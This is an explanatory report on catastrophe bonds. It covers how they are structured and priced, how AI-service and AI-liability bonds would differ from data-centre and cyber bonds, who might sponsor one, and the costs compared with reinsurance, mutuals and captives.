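# AI-risk catastrophe bonds: how they would be built and priced, and whether one will be issued before 2030

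## What a catastrophe bond is and what would make one an AI-risk bond

A catastrophe bond is a security whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens, and otherwise get it back with a high coupon. Insurers have used these bonds since the mid-1990s to pass the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes to hedge funds, pension funds and specialist asset managers. They are a type of insurance-linked security (ILS), an investment whose return depends on insured losses. An AI-risk bond would work the same way, but the defined event could be the failure or malfunction of an AI service that many companies rely on, or court rulings that hold companies liable for harm their AI systems did. By early December 2026 no such bond was publicly known, although brokers and fund managers had spent much of the year discussing bonds for the AI industry.

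### How the money moves

The party that wants protection, called the sponsor, is usually an insurer or a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers), and occasionally an ordinary company. A separate company, the special purpose vehicle, issues the bond and holds the investors' money as collateral. It pays the sponsor if a disaster meets the trigger, which is the contract's test for whether investors lose money and how much. Because the vehicle is separate, the sponsor's creditors cannot reach the collateral if the sponsor goes bankrupt. The sponsor also doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay, since the vehicle already holds their money.

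Take an invented bond. An insurer in Florida wants $100 million of hurricane cover for one year. In a year without a disaster, the money moves like this:

1. Investors pay $100 million to the vehicle, which puts it in a collateral account and buys something safe, such as US Treasury bills. Suppose the bills earn 4%.
2. The insurer pays the vehicle a premium of $6 million.
3. The vehicle passes on the premium and the $4 million of interest, so investors receive $10 million.
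4. On the last day the vehicle returns the $100 million of principal.

The insurer has spent $6 million and got no payout, like a homeowner in a year without a fire. (Real deals also carry legal, modelling and banking fees, which this example ignores.)

Now suppose a hurricane strikes. The bond covers the insurer's losses between $300 million and $400 million. The lower figure is the attachment point, the loss at which investors begin to lose principal. The upper figure is the exhaustion point, the loss at which all of it is gone. In between, investors lose in proportion. If L is the insurer's loss, A the attachment point and E the exhaustion point, then

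share of principal lost = (L − A) ÷ (E − A),

with a floor of zero and a ceiling of one. A $350 million hurricane therefore takes half the principal. The vehicle sells $50 million of Treasury bills, pays the insurer, and returns what remains to investors.

| Insurer's hurricane loss | Vehicle pays the insurer | Investors receive, coupon included | Loss the insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $0 | $110m | $200m |
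| $350m | $50m | $60m | $300m |
| $500m | $100m | $10m | $400m |

These figures assume the hurricane comes late in the year. If it came earlier, investors would earn the coupon on a smaller principal for the remaining months.

Both sides need the expected loss to judge whether $6 million is a fair premium. The expected loss is a model's estimate of the average share of principal that investors lose in a year. Suppose the model gives a 98% chance of no loss, a 1% chance of losing half the principal and a 1% chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is then 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5% a year. The spread, which is the annual payment to investors above the return on the collateral, is 6%. Dividing the spread by the expected loss gives the multiple, which is 4 here. That is more generous to investors than the average multiples of 3.2 for bonds that pay on the sponsor's own losses and 2.4 for bonds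 that pay on a physical measurement, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* (2026).

The multiple also shows how far the model can underestimate losses before investors would have done better in Treasury bills. If the modeled expected loss is 1.5% and the multiple is 4, the spread is 6%, which would still just cover a true expected loss of 6%. More than a century of landfall records limits the errors in hurricane models. AI failures have no comparable record, so investors would have far less evidence for judging how large a multiple they need.

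Real deals follow the same pattern with more layers. In December 2025 Beazley, a London insurer with a large cyber business, bought $300 million of cover against major cyber events. The details come from Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in the deal directory that this trade publication keeps. The vehicle, PoleStar Re, sits in Bermuda and sold three classes of notes, each covering a share of a different slice of Beazley's losses:

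- Class C, $60 million, for losses between $500 million and $600 million
- Class B, $100 million, for losses between $600 million and $1 billion
- Class A, $140 million, for losses between $1 billion and $1.4 billion

With those slices, as Beazley first marketed them, a single $800 million cyber event would wipe out Class C and half of Class B but leave Class A intact. Beazley would collect $110 million. The deal's initial modelling put the yearly chance of any loss to Class A at just under 1%.

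PoleStar Re has an indemnity trigger, meaning one that depends on the sponsor's own losses. A parametric trigger depends on a measured quantity instead, as in Jamaica's $200 million storm bond of 2026. That bond also differs from the usual structure because the World Bank issues the notes itself. Jamaica pays its premium to the bank, as the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* explains, and the bank pays out, without first assessing damage, if a storm crosses one of 19 boxes on a map while its central pressure is below that box's threshold.

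### From Hurricane Andrew to a $67.6 billion market

Catastrophe bonds grew out of two disasters that insurers had badly underestimated. Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992, cost insurers about $15 billion and drove several out of business. The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994 and cost them more than $10 billion. Most of California's home insurers then restricted or stopped sales of new policies. Reinsurers reduced their cover and raised prices.

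Brokers and bankers turned to the capital markets, where a loss large enough to ruin a reinsurer was small compared with the total value of American shares and bonds. Because of Hurricane Andrew, insurers had also begun to take computer models of storms seriously. The models mattered as much as the money, because fund managers who know nothing about buildings will buy hurricane risk only if someone can quantify it. Artemis' *What is a catastrophe bond?* dates the start of the market to the mid-1990s, when the first bonds were issued.

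Some early participants are still in the market. California responded to the Northridge earthquake by creating a public insurer, the California Earthquake Authority, which sponsored another $425 million of earthquake bonds in June 2026. USAA, an insurer for military families, sponsored one of the first large hurricane bonds in 1997 and another $825 million of catastrophe bonds in May 2026. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) lists both 2026 deals.

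The catastrophe bond market is large and still growing. In late November 2026, $67.6 billion of bonds were outstanding and sponsors had issued $22 billion since January, according to the running count on Artemis' front page, *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. At the end of 2025, $61.3 billion was outstanding, after a record $25.6 billion of issuance that year (Artemis, *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report*, 2026). Evans reported on 23 November that 2026 issuance under Rule 144A, the US rule that lets issuers sell unregistered securities to large institutions, was also set to break the annual record (*144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026*, 2026). Totals differ slightly depending on what each compiler includes. For the first half of 2026, Artemis counts almost $18 billion, while Swiss Re's *ILS market insights* (2026) lists a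 little over $17 billion in 64 deals.

The timing of catastrophe bond issuance still depends on the weather. Insurers want cover in place before the Atlantic hurricane season opens in June, so issuance reached $11.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to $948 million in the third. *Catastrophe bond market keeps record pace after above-average Q3* (Evans, 2026) describes the latter figure as above average for a third quarter.

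Weather and earthquakes also make up nearly all of the risk. Artemis found that property catastrophe bonds under Rule 144A accounted for more than 99% of issuance in the second quarter, and bonds on American perils alone for 81%. Nine sponsors entered the market for the first time, a quarterly record, and all of them, including Tajikistan and the Kyrgyz Republic, sought cover for natural perils. Investors have thus shown that they will accept an unfamiliar sponsor, and even an unfamiliar country, when they already know how to model the peril. With an AI-risk bond, they would have to accept an unfamiliar peril.

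### Four things people call an "AI" bond

The phrase "AI catastrophe bond" could mean several products with little in common. (It can also mean no product at all. The headline of Willard (2026), in *AI to drive catastrophe bond expansion, including into data centre risks*, covers both the bond market's own use of AI and the buildings that house it.)

A property bond on a data centre pays when an earthquake, hurricane, flood or tornado damages the buildings and machines. Demand from AI companies is why developers are building so many data centres, but AI does not cause the losses that the bond covers.

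A cyber bond reimburses an insurer for claims from a major cyber incident above an agreed threshold, called the attachment point (Pain 2024, *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*). An attacker could use AI to find the weakness or write the malicious code behind such an incident, and investors in a cyber bond such as PoleStar Re would lose money as they would after any other attack. This resembles silent AI cover, which is insurance of AI-caused losses under policies that neither name nor exclude AI.

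An AI-service bond would pay out when an AI system that many businesses depend on fails. The obvious candidate is a foundation model, a general AI model that many companies build products on. The model might go offline for two days, or a faulty update might make it give wrong answers in thousands of products at once. The second failure would be harder to measure and could well cost more.

The existing bonds most similar to an AI-risk bond are Cumulus Re, a series of small cloud-outage bonds sponsored by the reinsurer Hannover Re. The latest, for $35 million, dates from March 2026. According to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026), the trigger uses data on outages in major US cloud regions, and earlier deals required a service to be down for more than 24 hours. The 2026 notes pay no coupon. Investors bought them at 93% of face value and will get the full amount in April 2027 if no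 covered outage occurs. If a covered outage took down an AI service running in one of those regions, the bond would pay Hannover Re. It would pay nothing if the AI model failed while the servers ran normally.

An AI-liability bond would pay out when court rulings or settlements require AI developers, or the companies that use their systems, to compensate people those systems harmed. The ILS market has less precedent for this kind of bond. Investors have begun to take ordinary liability risk, but mostly through funds and sidecars, which give them a share of an insurer's premiums and losses across a whole book of business. Artemis calls this a developing segment. Unlike hurricane damage, which happens within a day, liability claims can take years to surface and settle.

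The AI-service bond and the AI-liability bond count as AI-risk bonds. So does a cyber bond whose terms expressly cover AI failure, such as one that lists a foundation-model outage among its insured events. A data-centre property bond does not count, nor does a cyber bond that would happen to pay after an AI-assisted attack.

A fair objection to excluding ordinary cyber bonds is that they already transfer some AI risk to the capital markets. AI-assisted attacks may prove to be among insurers' largest AI-related losses, and bond investors already bear part of those losses. However, investors do not yet appear to have agreed on a price for a contract that names the failure of an AI system, based on an estimate of its probability. A forecast about AI-risk bonds is interesting mainly as a forecast of whether they will.

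### The data-centre bonds of 2026

Most discussion of AI and catastrophe bonds in 2026 was about insuring data centres, which now need more cover than ordinary insurance can provide. The broker Aon estimated that a single campus can need more than $10 billion of cover, Insurance Insider ILS reported in March. That is about 15% of the catastrophe bond market. The reinsurer Swiss Re expects AI data centres and renewable-energy projects to generate about $200 billion of premiums between 2026 and 2030, according to Artemis' *Swiss Re sees $200bn premium in data centres, renewables by 2030*. ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026) reported in April that lenders want protection against fire, flood, the loss of expensive chips and interruptions to power and water before they finance a project. That same month, the chief executive of the broker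 Guy Carpenter said insurers were considering using capital from insurance-linked securities (ILS) to cover data centres, according to Artemis' *Insurers mull leveraging third-party capital to write more data centre business* (2026).

The bonds under discussion would provide up to $1 billion of property cover for one data centre or a group of them, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. Swiss Re sees a place for them in the upper layers of an insurance programme, which only a very large natural catastrophe would reach. Fund managers would rather cover a portfolio of sites than a single campus, because one storm is unlikely to hit all of them. For the first deals, many favour a parametric trigger. The data centre's own sensors might measure ground acceleration or a tornado's path across the campus, since a government sensor several miles away could record conditions quite different from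 those at the building.

Data centres are hard to model and value mainly because of their chips. A product director at the modelling firm Moody's told Insurance Insider ILS that contents now make up 50% to 75% of a data centre's value, up from 30% to 50% a few years ago. The Nvidia processors inside typically have a shelf life of one to three years, so a three-year bond could outlast the hardware it covers, and new processors sit next to old ones worth far less. One fund manager declined data-centre reinsurance at the January 2026 renewals because of doubts about how to model and value the contents. Business interruption is also hard to model. A storm that hits an electrical substation miles away can idle a campus without damaging it, and modellers disagree about how much that would cost. One expects good backup systems to limit the losses, while the ILS director at the data firm Verisk warns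 that lost income could exceed the damage to building and contents together.

Opinion is divided on the prospects for data-centre catastrophe bonds. People in the market told Insurance Insider ILS in March that the first one could come within two years. In June, *Data centre catastrophe bonds may not be the El Dorado* (Adler, 2026) compared the effort to the search for the mythical city of gold. On 1 December, *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* (Willard, 2026) reported that industry leaders at a webinar said ILS investors had enough capital, but that price and concentration were still unresolved.

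None of these problems depends on what the chips compute. If a tornado in the American Midwest destroyed a hall of processors running a chatbot, the owner would lose as much as if the machines had been rendering films. The chance of the event depends on the weather, and the size of the loss depends on the walls, the layout and the price of hardware. An investor could price the bond well without knowing whether AI models are reliable, and would have no reason to sell after learning that they are dangerously unreliable.

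Bond investors probably already hold some of the risk of storm damage to data centres. In a commentary in Artemis's second-quarter report, Verisk notes that data centres have become more prominent among the commercial properties in states exposed to severe thunderstorms. Many bonds cover American insurers against several perils, including storms, though nobody considers them AI bonds.

Investors also seem to charge much more for a peril they do not understand than for earthquake damage to an expensive building. An executive at Guy Carpenter told ProgramBusiness that a data-centre bond could yield at least two percentage points more than comparable government debt. At the average multiple for parametric bonds, two points would correspond to an expected loss of about 0.8% a year. Beazley's Class A cyber notes had a similar modelled expected loss, 0.82%, but pay 7 points. The true gap may be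 smaller, because two points is a minimum and no data-centre bond has yet tested it. Swiss Re similarly lists cyber catastrophes with pandemics and terrorism as risks for which government support may make sense, but regards AI data centres as fundamentally insurable by private companies.

The same tornado could trigger an AI-service bond if the campus ran a foundation model and thousands of companies lost access to it for two days. A bond that pays on hours of outage might pay regardless of the cause. But the loss would then fall on the model's customers, and it would be large because so many of them depended on one supplier.

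### What sponsors have issued, and why the definition decides the forecast

| Class of bond | On the public record by early December 2026 | AI-risk bond? |
|---|---|---|
| Property bond on data centres | None issued; brokers still at the design stage | No |
| Cyber bond without AI terms | Several, most of them from Beazley | No |
| Cyber bond that expressly covers AI failure | None | Yes |
| AI-service bond | None; Cumulus Re covers cloud outages only | Yes |
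| AI-liability bond | None | Yes |

Beazley alone had $670 million of cyber catastrophe bonds in force in December 2025, according to *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond* (Gallin, 2025). On 23 November 2026, it sought at least $200 million through another cyber bond, as reported in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Artemis, 2026).

The evidence for the "none" entries varies in strength. There is direct evidence for data-centre bonds, which Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* still described in late November as "being discussed and designed", though it added that other ILS arrangements for data centres were already in use. For AI-service and AI-liability bonds, the evidence is mostly that no deal has been reported. Artemis lists all 48 deals of the second quarter of 2026 by sponsor and peril, and none of them covers AI. For the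 months since then, the only evidence is that no such bond has been announced. This is fairly strong evidence for publicly marketed bonds, because the first AI-risk bond would be news in a market that eagerly reports its firsts. It is weaker for private placements. Three of the second quarter's private deals, worth $2 million to $15 million each, are listed with an unknown sponsor and unknown property risks. A cyber bond's confidential offering document could also contain a clause on AI failure that no outsider has seen.

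Whether an AI-risk bond will be issued by 31 December 2029 depends heavily on the definition. If the term includes any cyber bond that an AI-assisted attack could trigger, such bonds already exist. If it includes data-centre property bonds, a forecaster would start with fairly high odds, since market participants expect the first one by about March 2028, but would lower them somewhat because those participants hope to sell the product. If it excludes both, no qualifying bond is known to have been issued.

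Some foreseeable deals would come close to the definition of an AI-risk bond without meeting it. The data-centre discussions of March 2026 listed cyber among the possible perils, but a property bond with a cyber section would meet the definition only if it named AI failure. Someone may well announce a contract that pays for earthquakes as "the first AI catastrophe bond", but it would not qualify either. A cyber bond that expressly covered AI-assisted attacks would also fall outside the definition, because the insured event would be an attack on computers, not the failure of an AI system. Private reinsurance of AI liability that investors backed with cash would be an insurance-linked security, but not a bond.

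## Who would sponsor an AI-risk bond, and when it beats other cover

In most years, the sponsor of a catastrophe bond pays a premium and receives no payout. An organisation will sponsor one only if it faces a risk of loss that it doesn't want to keep and can't transfer more cheaply. Four kinds of organisation might face such a risk from AI.

| Possible sponsor | AI loss it carries | Book of policies to transfer |
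|---|---|---|
| Insurer with silent AI cover | Claims under cyber, professional liability and other ordinary policies | Yes, a large one, but few insurers know how much of it is AI risk |
| Insurer or reinsurer with affirmative AI cover | Claims under policies that name AI failures | Yes, but small and young |
| Mutual insurer owned by AI companies | Its members' largest liabilities | None yet, since the mutual is only a proposal |
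| Frontier AI developer | Its own lawsuits, and compensation it has promised to customers | No, only its own liability |

The last column matters because a modeller can study a book of policies, count the customers and estimate what a bad year would cost, whereas a developer has a single set of liabilities and knows far more about them than any investor does.

### Insurers with silent AI cover

If an accounting firm's AI agent invents deductions on clients' tax returns and the clients sue, the firm's professional liability insurer will probably have to pay, because the policy covers mistakes in the firm's work and doesn't mention AI. This is called silent AI cover, and it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London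 insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The chief executive of Testudo, a startup that sells AI cover, told S&P Global that many insurers don't know they could face such claims. His company benefits if insurers worry about this, but the surveys also suggest that insurers underestimate the risk.

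These insurers hold the most AI risk but have the weakest reason to sponsor a bond for it. To write the contract, they would have to work out which of their claims AI causes. It is much easier to stop covering AI, and several have begun to.

Verisk, which drafts standard wordings that any American insurer can adopt, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion, which applies to professional liability, fiduciary liability and the policies that protect company directors. It removes claims over the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Afroze, 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). Afroze dates the filing to December 2024, while other researchers put it in late 2025. AIG and Great American also filed exclusions. An insurer that adopts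 such wording may lose some customers, but it pays no premium to transfer the risk.

Cyber insurance went through the same change a few years earlier. After the NotPetya malware of 2017 led to claims under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind, Lloyd's told its members to state in their property reinsurance contracts whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. Insurers such as Beazley now sell policies specifically for cyber losses, and Beazley's bonds protect that business. If AI follows the same path, silent cover will have to become affirmative cover before anyone sponsors an AI-risk bond.

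An insurer that already sponsors cyber bonds could take a shortcut by adding AI failure to the events that a new bond covers. It would not need to separate its AI claims from the rest, because the bond would pay based on total claims.

### What insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of the market. It compares 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss, mostly from catalogues that security researchers use, with 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items were AI products or endorsements, six were ordinary lines such as cyber and directors' liability, and six were exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to find sources and check consistency. They settled disagreements by discussion and gave any combination they still disputed the more cautious code.

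| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: the insurer says it covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent: the policy neither names nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The last column is not evidence that insurers cover about half of AI risk. Insurers seldom publish finished contracts, so the coders worked mostly from marketing pages and public filings. If a product page mentioned hallucination, they coded hallucination as covered. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative count an upper bound. The share also depends on which products went into the table, and more than half were included because they insure AI. Four products (from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo) account for 137 of the 243 affirmative codes.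 The table gives a startup's new policy the same weight as the whole cyber insurance market.

Berkley's exclusion removes 39 of the 55 threats and Verisk's removes only three, but Verisk's count may be too low. The coders counted only the threats that its published text directly captures, and a court could read its exclusion of claims "arising out of" generative AI much more broadly.

The cover also doesn't match the incidents very closely. In a companion paper, the researchers compared their threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world diverges from a model's training data, but none of the recorded incidents involved it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Gradual losses of accuracy rarely make the news, so the lack of recorded drift incidents probably reflects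 how incidents are reported as well as the level of risk.

Of the 55 threats, the failure of a foundation model on which many insured companies depend matters most for a bond. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments rely on just three providers. Leung and colleagues tested this threat against six conditions for insurability. It meets two, because the failure is random and customers don't cause it deliberately. It partly meets a third, because its probability is only partly measurable. It fails the other three, because the losses strike many policyholders together, have no clear maximum, and would require a premium that nobody would pay. None of the 26 items covers the accumulated loss across insurers.

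Leung and colleagues place catastrophe bonds fifth among six solutions in the order they expect them to form, even though that gap looks like an opening for bonds. They expect promises of compensation from AI providers, customers' use of a second supplier, captives or mutuals, and reinsurance pools to come earlier, and only a government backstop to come later. The order reflects their judgment, since none of the later structures exists yet for AI. They place bonds so low mainly because nobody has agreed on a trigger.

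### Insurers that sell AI cover by name

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its accuracy, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Most of the newer products come from startups. Armilla launched in April 2025 and offers limits of up to $25 million. AIUC offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit. Testudo began selling policies in January 2026. These startups are mostly managing general agents, which choose and price policies on behalf of an insurer that pays the claims. Armilla's insurers include Chaucer and Axis Capital. The insurer or its reinsurer would sponsor a bond.

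A bond could protect an insurer whose AI policies might produce many large claims at once. For example, an insurer might have 60 AI policies with a limit of $25 million each. If customers' AI systems fail independently, a bad year might bring three full claims, or $75 million. But if 20 of the customers use the same foundation model and a faulty update causes each of them a loss of the full $25 million, the insurer owes $500 million. It could bear the first $200 million of such a loss itself and buy cover for the next $300 million.

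No insurer is known to have an AI book like this one. Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote, and none of the AI products had a published loss history. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers. An insurer that does so no longer has the accumulated loss that would justify a bond.

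The exclusion may be hard to enforce, however. A claims adjuster would have to show that the fault lay in the foundation model and not in the software the customer built around it. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the customer's prompts on the bare model and checking any retrieval system that supplied the model with facts. This requires detailed logs, which many customers won't have kept. An insurer that doubted it could enforce the exclusion would still have some reason to buy protection.

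The most plausible early sponsor is an insurer that has already issued cyber bonds. Beazley has issued several, so it has a vehicle, a modelled cyber portfolio and investors who know it. It would spend less than a newcomer on setting up an AI-risk bond and have less to explain to investors. Leung and colleagues also list it among the insurers behind a Google Cloud insurance programme that added an AI endorsement in May 2025. However, nothing suggests that Beazley plans to name AI failure in a bond.

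### A mutual owned by AI companies

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members pay premiums that cover one another's claims, and all of them contribute more after a heavy loss. Owners of American nuclear plants have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Shipowners have had them since 1855, when conventional insurers were unwilling to cover their new liabilities for crew injuries and damage to other people's property.

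In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that AI developers should also form a mutual. It could inspect its members and pay for safety research that benefits them all. Members would have reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for the others' accidents.

A mutual would also need outside protection, since it cannot diversify across a handful of similar companies. The shipowners' clubs, for example, share any claim above about $10 million and together buy reinsurance for single claims of up to $3.1 billion. Afroze proposes a similar arrangement for companies that sell or use AI in finance, healthcare and hiring. Each industry's pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. A bond could provide some of that reinsurance.

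Trout and colleagues combine a mutual and catastrophe bonds in a design for insuring AI catastrophes, which they call a coverage tower. Each layer pays only after losses have used up the layer below it. Private money covers the first layers, and the government covers the excess. Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurers to contribute expertise to the mutual but not most of its capacity.

Catastrophe bonds may play only a modest role in covering AI risk. They can draw on far more money than the insurance industry has, but they are expensive because investors must put up the full amount of cover in advance. In cyber insurance, bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

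Trout and colleagues also doubt a more ambitious argument for AI bonds, that their prices would show how dangerous the technology is. In principle, a market price combines what each investor knows. But the developers hold most of the relevant information, and the contracts would be complicated. Somebody would have to assess the risk before anyone could sell the bond, and the price could hardly be more accurate than that assessment. On this view, a bond market depends on safety standards, underwriting and audits, and cannot replace them.

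That objection is convincing for a first bond. It would be weaker for later bonds, once investors could compare several deals and some had paid for their own research.

Many of the report's 37 authors have a commercial interest in the subject. The lead author and three others work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon and the modelling firm Moody's, all of which could earn money from a larger AI insurance market. One author works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. The report states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, or an employer's endorsement. These interests might lead the authors to overstate the demand for insurance and audits, but give them less reason to play down bonds, which Aon could help to arrange.

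The main obstacle is that no such mutual exists. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that one is unlikely to form unless policymakers require developers to carry insurance. Developers would have to disclose their safety practices to an insurer that their rivals partly own.

### The cover that AI developers have

The public evidence on developers' own insurance begins with an October 2025 *Financial Times* article, which Dey (2025) summarised for Reuters. People familiar with OpenAI's policy said the company had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but another person said the true figure was much lower. They all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company faced. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who later co-authored the coverage tower, said insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

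OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money instead, and discussed setting up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put the pool of investor money at roughly $60 billion. Anthropic was already putting some of its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied.

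In its S-1 filing for a stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also disclosed uncapped promises to compensate others and rising costs for directors' insurance (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

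None of this shows that a developer wants to buy a bond. Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The best-documented shortfall concerns copyright, which is a poor subject for a catastrophe bond because the claims arise from a developer's own decision, such as copying books to train a model. The lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025, alleging that chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, are closer to what an AI-liability bond would cover.

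### Reti and Weil's proposal

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for developers to sponsor bonds. A developer takes the insurer's place and pays the coupon, but the structure is otherwise the usual one. Reti and Weil leave the trigger open but suggest court decisions, measured events or industry-wide losses.

The plan's new feature is a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would score each developer's safety practices. The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that varied with the score, much as a company with a poor credit rating pays more to borrow. Developers would have to undergo independent audits and publish technical and operational measures of risk. Reti and Weil think an industry body or standards authority could build the index from the work of existing evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

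The price comes from two estimates. They put the expected loss at 2% of the collateral a year. Investors would receive that 2%, plus four to six times as much again for taking an unfamiliar risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

Their "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 leaves out the 2% expected loss. Calculated in the usual way, the multiple is 5 to 7. Whether investors would accept that multiple is a question of pricing, but the 2% is a guess that no loss record or published model supports.

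Reti and Weil estimate the size of the market from what developers might pay. If five companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) each contributed about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million of collateral at a coupon of 14%, or $500 million at 10%. They call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by regulation and growing confidence among investors.

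The initial amount is small for its purpose. The five companies together would have little more cover than OpenAI alone reportedly had in 2025. With separate bonds, each company's $10 million would buy $71 million to $100 million of protection, at most a fifteenth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. If they shared one bond, a single company's disaster could use up all the collateral and leave none for the other four.

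The effect on safety would be small too. If a bad score moved the coupon on a developer's $300 million bond from 10% to 14%, the developer would pay an extra $12 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the penalty would equal about an hour and a half of its sales. The same four points on a $5 billion market would come to $200 million a year, which a finance director would notice, especially if most of it fell on one company. The index might still matter because a published bad score could put off customers. It could also help people suing the company, which is a reason for developers to stay away.

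Reti and Weil add that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that AI is riskier than developers or regulators assume. That might be the reason, but investors also refuse bonds when they can't understand the contract or don't trust the risk model, and a failed sale alone would not show which reason applied.

Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk and could gain business from such a market. Weil is a law professor who studies liability for AI catastrophes and also co-wrote the coverage tower proposal.

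### What $300 million of protection would cost

Suppose a sponsor wants $300 million of protection for a year against an event that has a 2% chance of costing the full amount. The average loss is $6 million a year. Anyone who takes on the risk has to cover that average and earn a return on the capital set aside in case the event happens:

annual cost = average loss + r × K

Here K is the capital set aside and r is the return its owners want above the yield on Treasury bills. We assume r is 12%.

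The bond's price in the table below comes from Reti and Weil. Insurers and reinsurers don't publish prices for AI cover of this size, so the other rows use assumed amounts of capital. The costs include the average loss wherever the sponsor keeps the risk, but exclude fees and taxes.

| Source of the $300m | Assumption | Average annual cost | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | Coupon of 10–14%, from Reti and Weil | $30m–$42m | Investors |
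| Reinsurance, risk well spread | Reinsurer sets aside $100m | $18m | Reinsurer |
| Reinsurance, risk not spread | Reinsurer sets aside $300m | $42m | Reinsurer |
| Mutual with five members | Each member contributes $60m | $13.2m per member | All members |
| Captive, fully funded | Developer sets aside $300m | $6m–$42m | Developer |
| An insurer's own capital | Insurer sets aside $150m | $24m | Insurer |
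| A developer's own cash | Nothing set aside | $6m | Developer |

The two reinsurance rows largely explain how much demand there is for bonds. A reinsurer that also covers Japanese earthquakes and European floods can use the same capital to back all three risks, because they rarely cause losses at the same time. If it needs only $100 million of capital for the AI contract, it can charge $18 million. A bond's collateral cannot back other risks, so investors must put up the entire $300 million and want a return on all of it. An insurer that can get reinsurance for $18 million has no reason to pay at least $30 million for a bond.

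A bond is more certain to pay than reinsurance because the vehicle already holds the cash. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the reinsurer could not pay after an AI disaster. The average loss from that risk is 2% × 10% × $300 million, or $600,000 a year, while the bond costs at least $12 million more. The insurer would value the added safety at more than $600,000, because the shortfall would come in its worst year, but probably not at 20 times as much.

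The bond becomes competitive when the reinsurer can no longer spread the risk. With these numbers, the cheapest bond costs the same as reinsurance if the reinsurer has to set aside $200 million, two thirds of the cover, and less if it has to set aside more. A reinsurer could reach that point if the failure of one foundation model led to claims from many of its cyber and liability customers at once. The reinsurer might also refuse to cover the risk at any price, leaving the insurer to choose between the bond and its own capital. Using its own capital costs $24 million in this example, so the insurer would buy the bond only if losing $300 million would threaten its solvency or credit rating.

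The mutual looks cheap because its five members share a fund of $300 million. If their disasters are independent, the chance that two or more members suffer one in the same year is only about 0.4%. If one flaw causes disasters at all five at once, the fund has $60 million for each, and every member just gets its own contribution back. The mutual would want a bond to cover that case, which is also the one investors would be most nervous about covering.

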